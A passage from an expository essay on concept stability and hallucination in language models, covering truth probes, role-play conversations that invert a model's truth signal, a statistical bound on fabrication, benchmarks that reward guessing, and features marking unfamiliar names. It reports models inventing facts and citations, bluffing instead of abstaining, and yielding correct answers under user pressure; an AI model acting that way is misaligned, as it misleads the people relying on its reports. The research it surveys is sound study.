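where HSIC measures how closely the entries of two tables rise and fall together. A value of 1 means that the models arrange the items identically apart from scale, and 0 means that the arrangements are unrelated. One comparison used about 300 different words in the same sentence. Another used 40 words, each in 100 passages from Wikipedia, and compared the occurrences of a word with each other. In both, CKA stayed above 0.7 at matching depths for most pairs of models, with a small drop near the final layers. Scrambling the contexts reduced the agreement considerably, so it does not come from the words alone.

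Displacements were similar across models too. The researchers used the relations among displacements in Qwen2.5-7B to predict how held-out words would move in three other models. These predictions beat those made from shuffled relations, which did no better than chance.

They propose that concepts are stable because the relations among their context-dependent representations stay consistent, and flexible because the context moves each one in its own way. This would give the third view a precise form, and it would suit both sides of the argument among psychologists about whether people build concepts afresh each time. But the high CKA values come from comparing different models in the same context, not one model with itself across contexts. If two models both placed "bird" next to "aeroplane" in sentences about flight and next to "hamster" in sentences about pets, they would match each other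 perfectly in both contexts, even though the relations among the concepts had changed. To support the claim that these relations stay consistent across contexts, one would have to compare a single model's tables for two sentences.

The study is evidence that the movement is not just noise, since noise in one model would not predict movement in another. Displacements in more capable models were also more similar to those in Qwen2.5-32B, the most capable model in the set. This similarity had a correlation of 0.78 with scores on a general-knowledge test. Hu and colleagues point out that better training data could explain both the similarity and the scores, but if movement with context were a defect, stronger models would be unlikely to share more of it.

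### Where the line around truth falls

A probe for truth draws a boundary through the activations, with true statements on one side and everything else on the other. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested how far this boundary moves when researchers change what counts as true. They used 16 open models and statements about the locations of cities, the uses of medicines and the definitions of words. Besides true and false statements, they included two kinds that are neither:

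- *Familiar fiction*, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", which refers to the home of a cartoon character.
- *Unfamiliar inventions*, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates", which use names that a program made up.

The researchers fitted a probe to separate the true statements from all the others. They then relabelled the invented statements as true, refitted the probe to the same activations, and counted how many of its judgements changed, including true statements it now classed as not true. They repeated this with the statements from fiction. Relabelling the invented statements changed up to 40% of the truth judgements, with the largest effect for word definitions, while relabelling the fiction never changed more than 8.2%.

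The likely reason is that the fictional statements are grouped more compactly than the invented ones. A small adjustment to the boundary is enough to include the fictional statements. A straight boundary has to turn further to include the invented ones, which leaves some true statements outside. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity. Bikini Bottom appears many times in a model's training text, so the model has associations that set it apart, whereas Norminsk does not appear there.

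Their own analysis of spelling suggests another explanation. Letter pairs occur at similar frequencies in the invented names and the names in true and false statements, but at noticeably different frequencies in the fictional names. Fiction could therefore have been easier for the probe to isolate because its names are spelled differently. Testing unfamiliar names spelled like those in cartoons would help decide between the explanations.

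"Stability" also has an unusual meaning in this study. The researchers changed the labels between the two probes and kept the model's activations fixed. A large shift shows that the model doesn't cleanly separate truths from statements that merely sound like facts, but not that its treatment of any particular truth varies from one occasion to the next. The finding matters more for fabrication, because a model that represents "Norminsk is in Jamoates" much as it represents real geography has one less signal to stop it from asserting such things.

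### When a conversation reverses true and false

In Lampinen and colleagues' main experiments, the activations themselves change. After the trouble with opposite day, they fitted a new probe to questions asked both with and without the opposite-day exchange, so that it could no longer rely on the expected answer. They then had Gemma process two long conversations as though it had written the chatbot's side. In one, the chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. At each turn, the researchers computed the margin

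Σ [φ(q, correct answer) − φ(q, incorrect answer)]

over a set of questions. A positive margin means that correct answers look more factual to the probe, and a negative one means that incorrect answers do.

For basic science questions, the margin stayed roughly the same. For questions about the topic of the conversation, it turned negative. Gemma's accuracy on the questions followed a similar pattern:

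| Questions about | No earlier conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

Lampinen and colleagues count "no" as the correct answer when the model is asked whether it has conscious experiences, which some philosophers would dispute. They included the chakras because the right answers are less ambiguous. The effect can also spread to identity questions that were meant to be neutral, such as whether Gemma is a large language model. Accuracy on these fell by 27 points after a conversation in which the chatbot claims to be divine.

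If a stable concept must have the same internal signature throughout a conversation, this is a clear failure. But several findings suggest that the model was playing a part and had not lost what it knew. When the text was an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker. If the model had overwritten its knowledge on one turn, it could not have returned to it on the next. The content of the text was also not enough to produce the effect, since the representations barely changed after a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, which the user had plainly requested as fiction.

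The reversals were somewhat weaker in a Gemma model with 12 billion weights and almost absent in one with 4 billion. This suggests that they don't come from a poor grasp of the concepts, since the smaller models should then have shown more of them. However, the evidence covers only one family of models and few conversations.

A sceptic could still reasonably reply that if the signal for truth follows the role the model is playing, perhaps no signal in the model tracks truth regardless of role. The experiment can neither rule this out nor establish it, because the researchers trained their probe to withstand only one kind of pretence. A probe trained across dozens of roles might find a direction that stays stable in all of them. The researchers also did not show that the model uses the direction they measured, because they recorded the activations after supplying the answer, when those activations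 could no longer influence it.

In a separate set of interventions, made before the model answered, pushing the activations along one direction could change the model's behaviour one way early in a conversation and the opposite way later. This raises a problem for the causal test of stability, under which a stable concept should have the same effects each time. But the concept may only have come to be represented along a different direction, in which case a push that once strengthened it may now have no effect on it or weaken it.

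### Telling a moved concept from a lost one

A concept has moved rather than broken down if its content is still there in a new form. Redrawing a map with south at the top moves every town, but one rotation puts them all back. If someone had shuffled the towns at random, no single rule would do so.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, turned this idea into an experiment. They gave three language models the same texts with different instructions, such as "What topic is this text about?" and "What emotion does this text express?" They also tested three models that handle images. For each pair of instructions, they looked for a rule f that converts the activations under the first into those under the second. They tried increasingly flexible rules:

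1. *Translation:* add the same vector to everything.
2. *Rigid transformation:* also rotate or reflect the whole arrangement and change its overall size.
3. *Axis scaling:* also stretch it by different amounts along different directions.
4. *Affine transformation:* allow any linear mixing of the dimensions.
5. *Nonlinear transformation:* allow curved distortions as well.

The rule had to be the same for every text, and the researchers tested it on texts they had not used to find it. They then ran the model with the first instruction, replaced the last token's activations in one layer with the converted ones, and let the model continue. If the rule had captured the second instruction's effect, the model should answer as though it had received that instruction.

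Translations and rigid transformations explained much of the change in the activations and moved the answers some way towards those for the second instruction. Affine transformations, unlike these, came close to reproducing the arrangement of activations that the second instruction produces, and they improved the answers further. In these models, much of an instruction's effect on a text's representation therefore looks systematic and fairly simple.

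Nobody has shown that the same holds for Gemma's reversals. We can at least rule out the simplest rule, because adding a vector *c* to both answers leaves the margin unchanged:

w · (h⁺ + c) − w · (h⁻ + c) = w · (h⁺ − h⁻)

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the activations for the correct and incorrect answers. The conversation must have shifted the two differently. A researcher could use half the questions about chakras to fit a more flexible rule that converts the activations after the conversation into those before it, then apply the rule to the other half. If the model gave the right answers again, its knowledge would have survived in a changed form. If every question needed its own correction, the sceptic's reading would be more plausible. The test needs held-back questions because a sufficiently flexible rule could otherwise supply the answers itself.

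The same kind of intervention could show why the tarvel list went wrong. A researcher would save the activations for "tarvel" on turn 12, convert them with a rule fitted to other words, and insert them into a new conversation that never defines the word. The model would then sort new tasks into tarvels and non-tarvels. Any consistent sorting would have to come from the inserted activations. If the model picked out the tasks that two people must approve, it had the right concept on turn 12 and failed to apply it. If it picked out the tasks that two people carry out together, the concept had changed. Random sorting would be harder to interpret, because a few vectors may not be enough to carry a definition. The researcher would first need to check that activations from an early turn, when the model still used the word correctly, produce the right sorting.

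## Why training produces confident fabrication

DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong dates for Adam Kalai's birthday. It had probably never learned the date, in which case no rule for converting its activations could recover it. Kalai and colleagues attribute such inventions to how companies train and test models, whereas sceptics take them as a sign that the model does not represent people at all. On Kalai's account, pre-training leads a model to write some falsehoods even if everything it has read is true, and later training leaves many of them in place because the usual tests reward guessing.

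### From writing statements to judging them

The argument compares writing a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Writing is in some sense harder, because a writer who never errs must implicitly reject every false statement they might have written. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by showing how to use any language model as a judge. If the model judges badly, it must also make mistakes when it writes.

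Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of errors, counting only plausible texts. A wrong date for someone's birthday belongs to E, while the right date and "I don't know" both belong to V. The training text follows a probability distribution p and contains no errors. A base model, the product of pre-training alone, gives each text x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate is the total probability that it gives to errors:

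err = p̂(E)

Half the texts in the judging task are valid ones drawn from p, and half are errors picked at random from E. The judge looks up the probability p̂(x) and accepts the text if this is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err_iiv be the share of texts that it misjudges ("iiv" stands for "Is it valid?"). Then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. The last term, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, measures a particular kind of calibration. It is the gap between how often the model writes texts that the judge accepts (the set A) and how often such texts occur in the training text.

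The proof takes four steps:

1. Valid texts and errors each make up half of the task. So 2 · err_iiv equals the share of valid texts that the judge rejects plus the share of errors that it accepts.
2. The judge accepts an error only if the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors it accepts therefore cannot exceed the probability that the model writes one of them.
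3. The share of valid texts it rejects is 1 − p(A). This is within δ of the probability that the model writes something outside A.
4. Anything the model writes outside A is either an error or one of at most |V| valid texts, each with a probability no greater than 1/|E|. The valid ones contribute at most |V|/|E|.

Adding these gives the inequality. It doesn't depend on next-word prediction or on how the network works, so it applies to any system that assigns probabilities to texts.

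The same inequality holds for questions if V and E are counted separately for each one. Suppose a user asks a base model about a stranger's birthday, and the people in its training text always answer such questions with a date. Ignoring leap years, 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong. With nothing to distinguish the dates, the model gives each a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half of the texts. Because it accepts nothing, δ is zero. The bound is then 2 × ½ − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The 2 in 2/364 counts the right date and "I don't know". The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or 99.7%.

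### Facts that appear exactly once

We can estimate how many questions will concern strangers with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It uses the share of observations that were the only one of their kind to estimate the chance that the next will be of a new kind. For example, if a birdwatcher has seen 100 birds, and 20 of them were the only one of their species, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%.

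Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, connected this estimate to hallucination. They considered facts that nobody could work out from other facts, such as that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. With a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training text, they proved that

hallucination rate ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 · (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n

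Here n is the number of training documents and MF is the number of facts that appear in exactly one of them, divided by n. The proof assumes that each document contains at most one such fact, that all such facts are true, and that the unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It also assumes that the unseen statements would occur equally often on average. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the bound depends heavily on this last assumption. Without it, the third term grows with the size of the training text until the bound guarantees nothing.

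Even with every assumption in place, the 2023 bound has little to offer on birthdays. With 364 false dates for every true one, its third term is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound is negative unless more than 82% of the statements about birthdays appear only once. The 2025 version fixes this. It also allows for questions and for "I don't know", which the earlier one did not:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

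The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by the number of training examples, N. |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question.

Suppose the training text contains 100 million answers to questions about birthdays. A million famous people account for 80 million of these answers, and the other 20 million each concern somebody who appears only once. The singleton rate is 0.20. The second term is 2/364, or 0.005, and the third is (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or 0.015. A perfectly calibrated base model will therefore get at least 18.0% of such questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model can do nearly this well, with an error rate of no more than 20.1% in this example.

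The 20 million people whose birthdays appear once serve only to estimate how often a question will concern somebody whose birthday never appeared. The model may have memorised all 20 million of those birthdays. The 20% is not a share of people, since 20 million of the 21 million people in the example, or 95%, appear just once. The bound also assumes that users ask about famous and obscure people in the same proportions as they appear in the training text. The error rate will be far higher for a user who asks only about obscure people, and close to zero for one who asks about Einstein.

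### What a perfect concept would not supply

A perfect concept of a birthday would include the facts that everybody has exactly one, that it marks the day of birth, and that a person's age goes up on it. None of this makes 3 July more likely than 15 June to be a stranger's birthday. The calculation already assumed that the model would give a real date or admit ignorance, so the bound is the same whether the model's concept of a birthday is perfect or poor.

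This is a serious problem for step 3 of the sceptic's argument. If we should expect even a model with a perfect concept to invent birthdays, then invented birthdays are not evidence that the concept is missing. They are not evidence that it is present either, because the bound also holds for a program that only counts how often each date follows each name.

The sceptics also argued that a system which represented a person would notice that it had no birthday for them. But noticing would make little difference to a base model, because it continues text the way people do, and people who begin a sentence about somebody's birthday nearly always know the date. Kalai and Vempala remark that such a sentence is unlikely to end with the writer admitting they have no idea, because the training text contains few retractions of that kind. The model therefore learns to write as confidently as people who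 know the date, even when it doesn't know it.

The theory also allows for errors caused by missing concepts. Errors in the judging task can arise because the facts follow no pattern, or because the model is too limited to capture a pattern that exists. Kalai and colleagues illustrate the second case with trigram models, which were common in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two words before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". The two preceding words are "out of" in both sentences, so the model makes the same prediction for each and is wrong at least half the time. More training text would not help, because the model cannot represent the connection between "she" and "her". This inability is close to what sceptics mean by lacking a concept.

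DeepSeek-V3 may have had a milder version of this problem when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answering 2 or 3 in ten trials. The reasoning model R1 spelled the word out and correctly found one. The errors useful to a sceptic are therefore those that some general pattern would have prevented. Giving 30 February as a birthday would be such an error, but giving the wrong day in July would not.

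A model can also err by repeating a falsehood from its training text. This is consistent with the misconceptions that Llama3-8B-Instruct and similar models repeated regardless of the prompt. A model can also answer wrongly when a question resembles a familiar one but has a different answer, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. Either kind of error can occur even if the training text contains the facts and the model has the concept of weight.

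### Whether fabrication is inevitable

A model can escape the bound by abstaining. Suppose it always answers "I don't know" to questions about strangers, although people in the training text answer with a date. The judge then accepts only "I don't know", which has probability 1 under the model and 0 in the training text, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. Making no errors requires a large δ, which means that the model no longer writes like the people in its training text.

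"Calibration" here has a slightly different meaning from the usual one. In the usual sense, a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. A model could be calibrated in a similar sense about its own answers. It could assign a 1 in 365 chance of being right to any birthday it gave for a stranger, and abstain because that chance is so low. Its δ would still be large, because δ compares the model's responses with the text, and a model that imitated the text faithfully would abstain only if people in the text did.

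Pre-training pushes δ towards zero. It minimises the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, a penalty that is high when the model gave a low probability to what came next. Suppose the model writes texts of type A 30% of the time when they make up only 20% of the training text. Scaling their probability down would reduce the penalty. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is the slope of the penalty with respect to this scaling, so δ is zero for a model that has reached a minimum, provided the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment. OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam are consistent with this. The base model's probabilities matched how often it was right, and reinforcement learning made the match worse. However, the exam tested a choice between four letters, while the theorem is about freely written statements.

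So they think hallucination is inevitable only for base models. They describe a program that never hallucinates. It answers using a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* that no computable model can avoid hallucination. They number all the models and all the questions, then define the truth so that the correct answer to question *i* differs from model *i*'s answer. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. They also claim that each model is wrong about infinitely many questions, but the printed proof assigns question *k* to model *k* mod (*k* + 1), which is always *k*, so each model is still assigned only one question. A numbering that repeated every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

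Even when repaired, this result differs from the one about birthdays. It shows that no model can be right about everything in every possible world. But if model *i* replies "I don't know" to question *i*, the construction makes something else the correct answer, so an admission of ignorance counts as a hallucination. Mohsin and colleagues give another argument, based on the fact that no program can work out for every program whether it will eventually stop. There the model can answer only yes or no, so it cannot abstain. They prove that a model cannot know everything, but not that it has to make up the rest.

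### The decline of invented references

References to books and articles provide a rough test of the statistical theory. Kalai and Vempala observed that a published article usually appears in many places, such as its authors' CVs and several online indexes. Few references appear only once, so the theory does not imply that models must invent them. Models still invented references constantly at the time, and Kalai and Vempala suggested that they might lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else.

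In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, write short literature reviews. They looked up the references and found that 55% were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. These rarely invented references, although some models still do.

The retest was part of a larger project in which Queen and Zou checked 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They call a finding expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remains. Invented references were among the 22 expired findings. Hallucinations in niche subjects and invented names for software packages had weakened but not expired. The difference between references and niche subjects fits the idea that repeated facts are easier to learn than rare ones,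 though models may also have improved on references because invented ones embarrassed their developers. The tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged had also expired, so some of the results on pressure from users describe a problem that is much smaller in newer models.

A model can cite a real source for a claim that the source does not support. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes Halluhard, a test of three-turn conversations about law, research, medicine and programming. On the research questions, web search reduced the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, gave references that did not exist from 38.6% to 7%. The error rate for claims that the cited source did not support fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, so a good deal of fabrication remained even when most of the sources were real. Error rates also depend heavily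 on the questions, since Opus 4.5 is far more recent than GPT-3.5 and still had the 38.6% rate without search.

Two audits found a steep rise in invented references in published papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 of those from 2025 were hallucinated. An audit of biomedical papers by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and others, reported in The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*, found that fabricated references rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026. It found only 4,046 in total among 97.1 million references. The two audits were of similar size, so the large difference between their totals must come from the papers they chose or from what they counted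 as fabricated.

This rise is compatible with the improvement in the models. More researchers use them, and Topaz suspects that some use older ones, according to UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*. Papers also take 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so those from early 2026 reflect what models wrote in 2025.

CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports that an AI app inserted a fake reference into one of Topaz's own papers while he was polishing the text, and that several reviewers missed it before an editor caught it. Topaz says this typically happens when an author states a fact and asks the AI for a source. The request assumes that a source exists, so "I don't know of one" is an unwelcome reply.

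The fabricated references in the biomedical audit looked genuine, which suggests that the models that wrote them already had a concept of a reference. Newer models probably fabricate less because they know more references, look more of them up, or decline more often when they find none. The drop in fabrication over three years doesn't by itself show how much each of these contributed, or rule out that the models' concepts also improved.

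### Why models answer when they could abstain

Users rarely talk to a base model. Companies fine-tune it first, and they could teach it then to admit ignorance. Fine-tuning does reduce some kinds of falsehood, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but it can also make a model hallucinate more. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on new facts first lowered its hallucination rate and then raised it. One possible explanation is that the early examples teach the model how to answer questions, while further training on facts it could not have known teaches it to give answers that go beyond its knowledge. Missing concepts don't easily explain this pattern, because the model would have to gain them and then lose them during the same training.

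Kalai and colleagues attribute confident fabrication mainly to how models are tested. They compare models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 60% sure can expect 0.6 points from answering and none from leaving the question blank. Even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so abstaining is never the best choice, whatever the student believes.

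Suppose two models take a 1,000-question test scored by the percentage of correct answers, and both can correctly answer 600 without guessing. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 400 and scores 60%. The second guesses at those 400, gets 80 right and scores 68%, but it also gives 320 false answers. A company that wants to top a ranking based on these scores will prefer the second model.

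Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". These nine include GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. In the tenth, WildBench, another language model scores each answer from 1 to 10, and the grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

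The remedy they propose is to subtract points for errors and to tell the model how many. The instructions for each question would name a confidence target *t*. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If the model is right with probability *c*, its expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. For a model that is 60% sure, the best choice changes as follows:

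| Target *t* | Points lost for an error | Expected score for answering | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a target of 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) The first row is ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Some exams for people work this way, including India's entrance exam for engineering colleges and, in earlier years, the American SAT. Researchers have also penalised wrong answers in special tests of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues want to change this practice by stating the target in the question, because otherwise no single policy is best and developers will disagree about how cautious a model should be. They also want to apply the penalties in the benchmarks that companies already compete on, because a few extra tests of honesty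 will not outweigh dozens that reward bluffing.

### Objections to the incentive account

The arithmetic is correct, but it shows only what a model would do if its training rewarded benchmark scores and nothing else. Showing that grading causes hallucination would require training two copies of a model, penalizing errors in only one, and comparing how often each makes things up. Kalai and colleagues support their account with their survey of benchmarks, not with such an experiment. Companies also train models on people's ratings of answers, and if raters prefer a full answer to an admission of ignorance, new benchmarks would not remove that incentive.

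Mohsin and colleagues list grading as one of several sources of hallucination. Another is training text, which has gaps, errors and outdated facts. They also see a conflict between creativity and accuracy, because raising the temperature makes a model's output more varied but also more often wrong. Temperature would not explain the birthdays very well, since if a model gives every date the same probability, choosing one at temperature zero is as much of a guess as drawing one at random.

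Answer length also matters. Right-or-wrong grading concerns a single short answer, but a chatbot often writes several paragraphs. In the Halluhard tests, models that reasoned more wrote longer and more detailed answers, which gave them more opportunities for error. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being false, an answer with 30 claims has about a 45% chance of containing at least one falsehood. Kalai and colleagues count any response with one or more falsehoods as an error, though they agree that it would be natural to distinguish degrees of error. Leaving out the least certain details would reduce a model's errors, even if the model never said "I don't know".

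Access to a search engine does not remove the incentive to guess, as they point out, because right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing whenever the search finds nothing. Search also does little to prevent errors such as the miscounted Ds.

Under the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, a penalty of 3 points will make a model abstain at 60% confidence only if something in the model distinguishes 60% from 90%. They leave open whether existing models can adjust their answers to a stated confidence target. They suggest testing this by asking the same questions under several targets and checking whether errors fall as the target rises.

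### What a hallucination rate measures

Hallucination rates in the Halluhard tests differed widely between models. The Decoder reports averages of 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 53.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. None of these models is current. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of about 60% without web search and about 30% with it. Web search adds text to the context but doesn't change the weights, so the rate halved without any change in the concepts the model had learned.

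A rate of this kind depends both on what a model knows and on what it does when it doesn't know. To isolate the second, one can compute a guessing rate:

wrong answers / (all questions that the model did not answer correctly)

A model that declines every question it cannot answer has a guessing rate of 0%, and one that always guesses has a rate of 100%. The rate does not measure how many questions a model gets right, so it does not show how far to trust the model's answers. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly at the other 100 has a guessing rate of 100%, but only 10% of its answers are wrong. A model that gets 300 right and 70 wrong and declines 630 has a guessing rate of only 10%, but 19% of the answers it gives are wrong. Some wrong answers are also not guesses, because they repeat a misconception that the model has learned.

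A difference in caution could be enough to produce large differences in the guessing rate, even if the model knows the same facts. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer to each of 100 questions, and 60 of those answers would be correct. If it answers whenever it is more than 50% sure, it answers all 100 and gets 40 wrong, so its guessing rate is 100%. If it has to be at least 75% sure, it declines them all, and its guessing rate is 0%.

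But the second policy also loses 60 correct answers. A model that could tell which 40 answers were wrong would reach a guessing rate of 0% without losing any correct ones. The number of correct answers therefore helps show why the guessing rate fell. If that number falls too, the model has mainly become more reluctant to answer. If it stays the same, the model has some way of recognising what it does not know.

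## Whether a model registers that it does not know

A model can guess less without losing correct answers only if something inside it separates what it knows from what it doesn't. The sceptic who argues from invented facts assumes that nothing does. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three dates for Kalai's birthday, its activations may have looked the same as when it gives Einstein's. Or they may have contained a sign that the date was missing, which did not change the answer. Researchers have found several such signs in other models. Most seem to indicate whether a name is familiar or whether the model is recalling something, which is not quite the same as whether the answer is true.

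### A refusal that familiar names switch off

Researchers at Anthropic studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose circuits they had traced. When Haiku simply continued a text that began "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it wrote "pickleball". When a user asked the same question in a chat, it apologised and said it could find no definitive record of a sports figure with that name. To the same question about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball". In March 2025, the researchers proposed this explanation:

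1. A group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever a user addresses the chatbot.
2. An unfamiliar name makes these features more active.
3. A familiar name activates other features, which stand for known people and known answers.
4. Those features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers.

The researchers tested the explanation by changing how active the features were. When they strengthened the "known answer" features during the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened the same features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with a word such as "Hypothetical". But activating the "unknown name" features did not stop Haiku from answering about Jordan. The changes also had to be very large compared with the features' normal activity. The researchers concluded that they had found only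 part of the mechanism.

The mechanism can fail when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named a famous deep learning paper that he did not write. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it said it could not name a paper with confidence. Karpathy's name had weakly activated some of the "known" features. Suppressing those features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer about Karpathy too.

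The sceptic held that a system which represented people would register when it had no birthday for one of them. On this account, Haiku registers when a person is unfamiliar, but it can fail to register that it lacks a particular fact about a familiar person. This crude check explains the invented paper without assuming that the model lacks the concept of a person or a paper. Kalai has published a lot, so his name could have caused the same mistake in DeepSeek-V3. One could test this by asking DeepSeek-V3 for the birthdays of invented researchers, which it should decline to give more often if the explanation is right. However, the evidence from Haiku comes from only a few prompts.

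### Known and unknown names in open models

An earlier study had found similar features in smaller models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out the cases in between. Then they used sparse autoencoders to look for features that separated the two groups, and gave each feature a score:

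s = (share of unknown names that activate it) − (share of known names that activate it)

The best feature in the smaller model responded to unfamiliar names of all four kinds. It was active for the misspelled name "Michael Joordan" and for a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". As expected, such features were also more active for 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

Changing the features changed what the models did. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma chatbot 100 questions about unknown names, and it declined to answer some of them. It declined nearly all of them when the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature. Refusals fell sharply when they altered the weights so that nothing in the model could write to that feature's direction. Strengthening the "known" feature had a weaker effect, but it led the model to invent facts about a non-existent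 basketball player, Wilson Brown. The effects were smaller in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

The features seem to work partly through attention. To answer a question about a person, the model copies facts from the vector for the person's name to the end of the prompt. The model attends less to unknown names during this step, and strengthening the "unknown" feature made it attend less to known names too.

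Ferrando and colleagues found these features with autoencoders trained on the base models, yet the features also controlled refusals in the chatbots. Evidently, pre-training had already produced the distinction between known and unknown names, and fine-tuning put it to use. A base model may therefore register a name as unfamiliar and still write confidently about the person.

Leaving out the cases in between made the features easier to find, but those cases include some of the partly familiar names that misled Haiku. A further experiment came closer to them by using only questions that a Gemma chatbot had tried to answer. The researchers looked for features that differed between right and wrong answers before the model began answering. The best one also responded to ordinary text about undisclosed information, such as the unknown cause of a fire. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a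 randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, was 73.2%, compared with 50% for guessing. The feature therefore gave some advance sign of a mistake, but not a reliable one.

The smaller Gemma model made little use of such signs when the researchers asked about its knowledge directly. When they asked "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, it leaned towards "Yes" even for names it did not recognise.

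### Errors that resemble knowledge

The paper that Haiku wrongly credited to Karpathy was in his field. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* that internal signals don't reveal errors of this kind. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". The correct answer is "Honolulu". They call "Chicago" an *associated hallucination* because the model draws on a real connection between Obama and the city, and "Tokyo" an *unassociated hallucination* because it depends little on what the model has learned about Obama.

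To see what an answer depended on, the researchers corrupted the activations for the person's name or blocked attention from the end of the prompt to the name. This changed the model's predictions a great deal for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but much less for unassociated ones. In the early layers of Llama, the activations at the end of the prompt were nearly identical across sentences. By layer 25, their average similarity had fallen to about 0.2 for correct answers and associated hallucinations, but only to 0.5 for unassociated ones. When little information about the person reaches the end of the prompt, the activations there stay similar across sentences of the same form.

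Cheang and colleagues then trained probes to detect each kind of error. They also fine-tuned Llama to decline 1,000 questions on which it had produced unassociated hallucinations, and to keep its answers to 1,000 questions it had answered correctly.

| Llama's original answer | Example | Number of answers | AUROC of the best-known probe | Declined after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Honolulu | 3,506 | – | 29.5% |
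| Associated hallucination | Chicago | 1,406 | 0.69 | 28% |
| Unassociated hallucination | Tokyo | 7,381 | 0.93 | 82% |

The fine-tuned model declined most new questions of the "Tokyo" kind, but it declined questions of the "Chicago" kind no more often than questions it could answer. Training on associated hallucinations instead worked badly for both kinds of error, with refusal rates of 33% and 23.5%.

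Cheang and colleagues conclude that models encode how they recall information and not whether it is true, but their results support a weaker claim. The AUROC for associated hallucinations was 0.69 in Llama and 0.63 in Mistral, which is poor but better than guessing, so the activations contain some information about these errors. Part of the contrast also comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They divided them by how much the answer relied on the name, so unassociated hallucinations showed less reliance on it, as one would expect. The resemblance between associated hallucinations and correct answers is more informative, and it fits the misfire in Haiku well.

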